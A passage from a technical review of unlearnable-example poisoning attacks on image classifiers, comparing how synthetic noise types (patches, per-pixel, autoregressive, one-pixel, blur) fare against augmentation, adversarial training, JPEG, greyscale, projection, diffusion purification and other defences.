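| CutMix | 17.7 | 32.3 |
| Fast AutoAugment | 24.4 | 41.6 |
| Mixup | 39.5 | 57.4 |

Patch noise did more damage than error-minimising noise in every case. Accuracy under patch noise was 13.5% with standard augmentation, and only Mixup raised it far above that.

In the autoregressive paper, Sandoval-Segura and colleagues tested three of these augmentations on four kinds of synthetic noise, at two ℓ2 lengths.

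| Noise | Length | Standard (%) | + Cutout (%) | + CutMix (%) | + Mixup (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 4 regions | 1.0 | 20.75 | 21.89 | 28.61 | 40.60 |
| 16 regions | 1.0 | 15.75 | 19.61 | 16.67 | 20.81 |
| Per-pixel, class-wise | 1.0 | 18.45 | 12.61 | 12.63 | 23.64 |
| Autoregressive | 1.0 | 11.75 | 11.90 | 11.23 | 11.40 |
| 4 regions | 0.5 | 57.48 | 67.47 | 67.72 | 66.80 |
| 16 regions | 0.5 | 47.35 | 39.64 | 32.67 | 49.02 |
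| Per-pixel, class-wise | 0.5 | 93.76 | 93.66 | 91.80 | 94.16 |
| Autoregressive | 0.5 | 14.28 | 12.36 | 18.02 | 14.59 |

The paper describes class-wise random noise as ineffective against these augmentations, but its results at length 1.0 don't support this. Per-pixel noise of that length kept accuracy below 24%, and Cutout and CutMix made the noise slightly more harmful. At length 0.5 the noise was ineffective, but it was already ineffective with standard augmentation. The length of the noise therefore affected accuracy far more than the choice of augmentation did.

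#### Why Mixup weakens some noise

If Mixup gives one image a weight of $\lambda$ and the other $1-\lambda$, the combined noise is $\lambda\delta_1+(1-\lambda)\delta_2$. The shortcut survives because this noise still indicates both classes and their proportions, but the noise becomes fainter relative to the photographs. In an equal mix, each perturbation shrinks to half its size, while the contrast of two unrelated photographs shrinks only to about 71%. An equal mix therefore acts somewhat like a 30% cut in the perturbation budget.

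That fits the results for the two region patterns, but not entirely those for per-pixel noise. Per-pixel noise seemed close to failing at length 1.0, yet Mixup raised accuracy by only five points.

Sandoval-Segura and colleagues explain the resistance of autoregressive noise by pointing out that these augmentations only scale or remove pixels, and that a matching filter still gives zero on scaled noise. The explanation is incomplete for Mixup, which also adds the noise of a second image. If $f_1$ is the filter that cancels the first class's noise, its response to the mixture is

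$$f_1\star\big(\lambda\delta_1+(1-\lambda)\delta_2\big)=(1-\lambda)\,(f_1\star\delta_2).$$

The response is no longer zero, but its size is proportional to the share of the second image. A network can therefore still predict the mixed label from the noise.

Cutout leaves most of the local rule intact. If it blanks out a 16×16 square inside a CIFAR-10 image, 576 of the 900 possible 3×3 windows in each colour channel lie entirely outside the square and still follow the rule. Another 196 lie entirely inside, where every filter gives zero because its entries sum to zero. Only the 128 windows that cross the border produce misleading responses.

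### Adversarial training

Adversarial training alters each image during training in whatever way most increases the network's loss, within a set radius $\rho$. The victim then solves

$$\min_\theta\;\mathbb{E}\Big[\max_{\lVert a\rVert\le\rho}L\big(F(x+\delta+a;\theta),\,y\big)\Big],$$

where $a$ is the extra change. A network can lower this loss only with features that $a$ cannot erase, and faint noise is easy to erase.

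Two unrelated noise patterns of length 1.0 are about 1.41 apart, so a change of length 0.71 can move an image's noise halfway to another class's noise. A radius of 0.5 is about 70% of that halfway distance. The calculation is the same for patches and per-pixel noise because it doesn't depend on where the pixels are.

Sandoval-Segura and colleagues trained three networks for each combination of noise and radius, using noise of length 1.0 on CIFAR-10.

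| Noise | $\rho=0.125$ (%) | $\rho=0.25$ (%) | $\rho=0.5$ (%) | $\rho=0.75$ (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 87.07 | 84.75 | 81.19 | 77.01 |
| 4 regions | 75.05 | 81.23 | 79.71 | 76.47 |
| 16 regions | 47.99 | 71.43 | 80.47 | 76.65 |
| Per-pixel, class-wise | 86.31 | 84.17 | 80.11 | 76.26 |
| Autoregressive | 33.22 | 57.08 | 81.27 | 79.07 |

At a radius of 0.5, all four kinds of noise have almost no effect. At 0.125, per-pixel noise lowers accuracy by less than a point, while noise with 16 regions lowers it by 39 points and autoregressive noise by 54. The order is the same as for noise of length 0.5 under standard augmentation, and patches clearly outperform per-pixel noise in both cases. This suggests that training against a weak adversary also acts much like reducing the noise budget.

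That advantage shrinks if the victim can try several radii. With the best radius for each noise, accuracy reaches 86.31% for per-pixel noise and between 80.47% and 81.27% for the structured kinds, a gap of five to six points. All are still well below the 93.62% that standard training reaches on clean data.

In their 2023 study, Sandoval-Segura and colleagues used a stronger adversary that could change every value by up to 8/255. ResNet-18 reached 86.18% accuracy with Yu and colleagues' patches, 85.74% with four regions, 86.36% with per-pixel noise and 84.09% with autoregressive noise, compared with 87.16% on clean data. Only the single altered pixel kept accuracy low, at 11.77%, because an adversary limited to 8/255 cannot undo a change many times larger.

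### Results from 2026

Researchers have since developed defences that work on the images themselves. *Dual-branch Robust Unlearnable Examples* (Wang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) compared seven defences using ResNet-18 on CIFAR-10, with 80 epochs of training and results averaged over three runs. It used each attack's default settings, so the noise lengths differ between attacks.

| Defence | Random noise (%) | Patch noise (%) | Autoregressive (%) | One pixel (%) | Class-specific blur (%) |
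|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 17.89 | 22.73 | 11.68 | 25.32 | 25.48 |
| Adversarial training | 84.72 | 81.19 | 83.80 | 40.28 | 49.32 |
| UEraser | 90.23 | 85.93 | 45.83 | 46.55 | 40.78 |
| Orthogonal projection | 89.39 | 89.73 | 29.45 | 88.98 | 28.66 |
| Greyscale | 60.94 | 67.83 | 38.87 | 27.33 | 22.89 |
| JPEG | 81.09 | 79.50 | 81.33 | 80.87 | 43.31 |
| ECLIPSE | 87.08 | 84.58 | 87.16 | 61.47 | 34.18 |
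| COIN | 81.56 | 24.68 | 33.67 | 79.09 | 72.02 |

The paper does not define its random noise, labelled URP. The noise is presumably class-wise and per-pixel, since random noise drawn separately for each image would not reduce accuracy to 17.89%.

Averaged over the table, autoregressive noise holds up better than patch noise, but a victim needs only one defence that works. The best defence against each type of noise gives 90% accuracy for random and patch noise, 89% for one-pixel noise, 87% for autoregressive noise and 72% for blur. Blur holds up best by this measure, but it also changes the images most visibly.

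### Greyscale and JPEG compression

Image shortcut squeezing, a defence that Liu, Zhao and Larson published in 2023, includes greyscale conversion and JPEG compression. Wang and colleagues describe greyscale as a remedy for low-frequency noise and JPEG for high-frequency noise. If this also held for synthetic noise, greyscale should work better on patches and JPEG on per-pixel noise. The results differ in this direction, but only slightly. Greyscale gives 67.83% for patches and 60.94% for random noise, each with a spread of about seven points, while JPEG gives 79.50% for patches and 81.09% for random noise.

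#### What greyscale removes

Converting to greyscale replaces the red, green and blue values with a weighted average, usually with weights of 0.299, 0.587 and 0.114. If the noise in the three channels is independent, averaging leaves it at

$$\sqrt{0.299^2+0.587^2+0.114^2}\approx0.67$$

times its original size per value. Photographs usually have similar values in all three channels, so they keep most of their contrast. The relative loss of noise depends on how the channels are related and not on the size of the blocks.

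Converting images to greyscale does not remove class-specific blur that is the same in every colour channel, because blurring and then averaging the channels gives the same image as averaging and then blurring. An isolated bright or dark pixel also usually stays visible.

Greyscale restored more accuracy against patch noise in *Perturbation-Induced Linearization*, probably because that team used shorter noise.

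#### What JPEG removes

JPEG separates brightness from colour, then divides the image into 8×8-pixel blocks. It describes each block as a sum of waves and rounds each wave's strength. *Shield* (2018), which proposed JPEG as a defence against adversarial examples, notes that the rounding suppresses high frequencies most because they matter least to human viewers.

If the victim uses a JPEG quality of 10 on the usual scale of 1 to 100, with the standard brightness table, JPEG rounds the strength of the finest wave to the nearest multiple of 495. Per-pixel noise of ±8/255 typically adds only about 8 to a wave's strength. Photographs contain little of the finest waves, so the result is nearly always rounded to zero, with or without the noise.

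By this reasoning, patches should survive JPEG compression better. An 8×8 patch that lines up with a JPEG block changes only the block's average brightness, which the same settings round to steps of 10/255. A change of 8/255 usually moves the average to the next step, so the patch survives in most images. Yet JPEG compression raised accuracy with patch noise to 79.50%.

The rounding may hide the patches without removing them. Each block's average can be off by up to 5/255, which creates false edges between neighbouring blocks. A network that detects patches by their edges would then find similar edges everywhere. JPEG also commonly stores colour at half resolution, which could weaken coloured patches further. Wang and colleagues did not test either explanation.

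Larger regions did not help the noise survive JPEG compression. When the team added four or 16 uniform regions to their own optimised noise, ResNet-18 still reached about 81% accuracy after compression. Low-frequency noise therefore does not necessarily survive compression.

#### A tint that survives JPEG

Wang and colleagues' full method, DUNE, combines faint optimised noise with a colour tint for each class. Both parts push an image's features towards those of a chosen wrong class. DUNE limited ResNet-18's accuracy to 28.88% after JPEG compression, and the tint alone, optimised against several networks, limited it to 31.93%.

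By contrast, the uniform tint of ±8/255 barely worked in Sandoval-Segura and colleagues' patch-size experiment. One likely reason is that DUNE's tint is stronger. DUNE limits the tint through three measures of image similarity, one of which adds a penalty only once the root mean square change exceeds about 25/255. The other two may keep the tint smaller in practice.

The tint is vulnerable to defences that remove or normalise colour. When the attack used only the optimised tint, converting images to greyscale raised accuracy to 64.44%. When the attack used the whole method, normalising each image's colour channels before JPEG compression raised accuracy to 67.97%, higher than any of the seven main defences did.

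### Orthogonal projection

The projection defence, which Sandoval-Segura and colleagues used to undo the damage from class-wise per-pixel noise, removes the directions that a linear classifier relies on. The classifier's weights form a matrix $W$ with one column for each class. The victim factors this matrix as $W=QR$, where the columns of $Q$ are at right angles to one another, have length 1 and span the same directions as the columns of $W$. The victim then replaces the images $X$, stored as columns, with

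$$X_r=X-QQ^\top X.$$

If a class pattern $v$ lies entirely in the span of $Q$'s columns, then $QQ^\top v=v$ and the projection removes it completely. The pattern's position matters, but augmentation doesn't interfere because the victim applies the projection to the stored images before they are shifted.

| Training data | ResNet-18, before (%) | ResNet-18, after (%) | ViT, before (%) | ViT, after (%) |
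|---|---|---|---|---|
| Clean | 94.37 | 90.16 | 84.99 | 74.14 |
| Yu and colleagues' patches | 25.75 | 87.99 | 29.40 | 74.77 |
| 4 regions | 10.32 | 86.87 | 15.00 | 67.20 |
| Per-pixel, class-wise | 10.03 | 90.37 | 29.66 | 73.05 |
| Autoregressive | 13.77 | 13.03 | 17.13 | 35.11 |

Spatial arrangement gives patches no protection here, since linear separability does not depend on it.

Autoregressive noise has no shared pattern for the linear classifier to find, so the classifier learns weights much like those it learns from clean images. Projecting out those weights removes some of the photographs' content and leaves the noise. If the noise's energy were spread evenly, removing ten of 3,072 dimensions would take away only about 0.3% of it. This account does not explain why ViT's accuracy improved by 18 points.

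The projection can remove most of the pattern common to a class from Yu and colleagues' patches, but it leaves much of the random part, which still follows a different rule for each class. Since accuracy recovered almost fully, the common pattern probably caused most of the drop in accuracy. That pattern was probably faint in their reshaped noise, which may help explain why the reshaped noise failed.

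### Purification and blending neighbouring pixels

A diffusion model learns to turn noisy images into clean ones. To purify a poisoned image, the victim typically adds enough random noise to mask the perturbation, then has the model reconstruct the image. The added noise also breaks the exact relationship between neighbouring pixels that autoregressive noise depends on.

ECLIPSE, one such method, raised accuracy to between 84% and 88% for random, patch and autoregressive noise in Wang and colleagues' comparison. It was less effective against one altered pixel and hardly helped against blur. A large bright dot may survive the added noise, and a diffusion model may not remove a blur that looks plausible.

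The team also tried other purifiers on patch noise. AVATAR, another diffusion method, gave 85.62% with ResNet-18. D-VAE, which compresses and reconstructs images with an autoencoder, gave 72.93%.

COIN produced a very different ranking. Li, Wang and colleagues designed it to counter class-specific blur, and it multiplies each image by a random matrix that blends nearby pixels. Accuracy rose to 81.56% for random noise and 79.09% for one altered pixel, but only to 24.68% for patches. The figures for VGG-19 were similar, at 78.55%, 74.14% and 25.04%.

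Random blending is the clearest case in the comparison where spatial correlation protects the noise. Like average pooling, it changes patches little but partly cancels random noise. Autoregressive noise also survived fairly well, at 33.67%, although blending should disturb its local rule. Some statistical differences between classes may remain after the exact rule no longer holds.

### Augmentation chosen to raise the loss

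UEraser creates several altered versions of each training image and trains on the one with the highest loss. A network that relies on a shortcut has almost no loss while the shortcut is intact, so a high loss suggests that the alteration has damaged the shortcut. The alterations include shuffling the colour channels and distorting brightness and shape.

In Wang and colleagues' tests with ResNet-18, the UEraser defence restored accuracy to 90.23% against random noise and 85.93% against patches, but only to 45.83% against autoregressive noise. On VGG-19, three runs against patches averaged 56.31% with a spread of ±40.31, so the defence evidently worked in some runs and failed in others.

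Dang, Sura and Xiong (2026), in *A Gradient based Adversarial Augmentation Framework for Mitigating Unlearnable Datasets*, used gradients to choose the alterations. They first train a surrogate $f_w$ on poisoned images until it relies on the noise. They then adjust a sequence of image operations $T_\theta$ to maximise

$$L\big(f_w(T_\theta(x)),y\big)-0.1\,\lVert\phi(T_\theta(x))-\phi(x)\rVert^2-0.1\,\lVert T_\theta(x)-x\rVert^2.$$

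The first term rewards changes that make the surrogate fail. The other two discourage large changes to the image's features $\phi$ and to its pixels. The team learned the sequence on error-minimising noise, where ResNet-18 reached 80.0% accuracy with it, and then applied the same sequence to autoregressive noise. They compared it with random choices from the same operations and with UEraser.

| Network, autoregressive noise | Learned sequence (%) | Random choice (%) | UEraser (%) |
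|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-18 | 22.10 | 48.01 | 89.36 |
| ResNet-50 | 20.91 | 46.15 | 89.87 |
| MobileNet-V2 | 17.59 | 48.05 | 87.65 |

Dang and colleagues suggest that the learned sequence transferred poorly because autoregressive noise is not linearly separable, unlike the error-minimising noise they used to learn the sequence. Their NTGA results weaken this explanation, because the sequence reached only 54.95% on NTGA even though a linear classifier can fully separate NTGA perturbations. They did not learn a sequence on autoregressive noise itself, which would show whether the poor transfer came from the method or from the mismatch between the two kinds of noise.

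The two papers also report very different results for UEraser, 45.83% in one and 89.36% in the other, for the same network and kind of noise. Dang and colleagues trained for 200 epochs instead of 80. They also give a noise limit of 8/255, and autoregressive noise within this limit is typically only about a third as long as the usual version. Either difference could explain part of the gap, so it remains uncertain how well autoregressive noise resists this defence.

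### Detecting the noise

A victim who can detect poisoning can choose a suitable defence or discard the data. One test is to fit a linear classifier to the images. It fits nearly all images with uniform regions or class-wise per-pixel noise, but only about half of clean images. The test could wrongly flag a clean dataset whose classes are unusually easy to separate.

*A Comprehensive Analysis of the Current Status of Neural Tangent Generalization Attacks* (2026) concludes that a victim cannot use linear separability to detect or manipulate autoregressive noise, because the noise leaves the linear fit unchanged.

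Zhu and colleagues developed another test that does not depend on linear separability. They add a large shift to the images, such as 0.5 on a scale from 0 to 1, and measure how well a network can still predict the labels. On clean data, accuracy drops significantly because the shift destroys much of the image content. On poisoned data, it stays high because the network relies on noise that survives the shift. They report this pattern for class-wise per-pixel noise, 16-region noise and autoregressive noise.

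An autoregressive filter's entries sum to zero, so a uniform shift does not change its output. This keeps flat areas of a photograph from interfering with this noise, but it also makes the noise easier to detect.

### Mixing in clean images

The structure of the noise hardly matters once a fifth of the training images are clean. In their paper on autoregressive noise, Sandoval-Segura and colleagues trained four ResNet-18 networks on each mixture of clean and poisoned CIFAR-10 images, and trained others on the clean images alone for comparison.

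| Training data | 5% clean (%) | 10% clean (%) | 20% clean (%) | 40% clean (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Clean images only | 74.97 | 81.01 | 87.90 | 90.84 |
| With 4 regions | 70.19 | 78.23 | 83.52 | 88.94 |
| With 16 regions | 67.24 | 76.52 | 83.01 | 88.03 |
| With per-pixel noise | 70.69 | 78.08 | 84.98 | 86.40 |
| With autoregressive noise | 62.69 | 76.13 | 83.28 | 87.63 |

When 20% of the images are clean, the four kinds of noise give results within two points of one another. The network cannot classify the clean images by noise, so it has to learn from their content, and 10,000 clean images are enough for it to learn a good deal.

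With 5% clean images, autoregressive noise seems the most harmful, but its four runs had a spread of ±5.58, so its lead over noise with 16 regions is uncertain. All the mixtures gave lower accuracy than the clean images alone, whereas Yu and colleagues had found a small gain from adding images with patches to 10% clean ones. Whether poisoned images are useless or harmful may therefore depend on the training settings.

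Optimised noise has the same weakness. *Efficient Availability Attacks against Supervised and Contrastive Learning Simultaneously* (2024) tested versions of error-minimising and error-maximising noise designed to work against more than one kind of training. When 20% of the training images were clean, accuracy was 87.6% to 91.2% with ordinary training and 79.7% to 85.5% with SimCLR, a contrastive method that learns features without labels by matching altered copies of the same image.

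Yu and Sakuma report that their optimised attack overcomes the 20% limit because they designed it for partly poisoned data. If so, the limit is not inherent to availability attacks, but their result does not show that a random recipe could also overcome it.

### Starting from a pretrained network

The experiments described so far mostly trained networks from random weights, but many people start with a network already trained on a large collection of images. In *When Priors Backfire*, Li, Xu and colleagues (2026) tested Yu and colleagues' patch noise by taking networks pretrained on ImageNet and training all their weights further on the poisoned data.

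| Network | CIFAR-10, clean (%) | CIFAR-10, patches (%) | CIFAR-100, clean (%) | CIFAR-100, patches (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-18 | 84.10 | 54.20 | 55.73 | 36.98 |
| ResNet-50 | 86.48 | 65.00 | 60.73 | 42.84 |
| VGG-11 | 88.39 | 55.63 | 63.62 | 39.26 |
| DenseNet-121 | 87.17 | 62.66 | 61.92 | 36.27 |

Patches still lowered CIFAR-10 accuracy by 21 to 33 points, but they no longer brought it close to chance. The drop was larger on SVHN, where ResNet-18's accuracy fell from 90.96% to 38.91%. SVHN's house numbers look less like the photographs in ImageNet, so pretraining may have provided fewer useful features for them.

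Li and colleagues attribute the higher accuracy to those existing features, which let a network link image content to labels before it starts to rely on the noise. To test this, they replaced the layers of a pretrained ResNet-18 with random ones, a few at a time. Accuracy on poisoned data fell steadily as they replaced more layers. This supports the broader finding that a poison's effect depends on whether a network learns the noise or the image content first.

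The comparison did not include autoregressive, region or class-wise per-pixel noise. Pretraining might weaken per-pixel noise the most, since even networks trained from scratch learn a lot about the images before relying on it. The effect on autoregressive noise is harder to predict, because pretrained filters might either help a network detect the noise's local rule or make that rule unnecessary.

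The team's attack, BAIT, uses optimised class-wise noise to counter pretraining. It adds the noise of one class to images of another and adjusts the noise until a pretrained network predicts the noise's class. The noise must therefore override content that the network already recognises. BAIT held the four networks to between 14.40% and 22.14% accuracy on CIFAR-10. Yu and colleagues create their patches without using a network, so nothing ensures that the patches are stronger than features a network has already learned.
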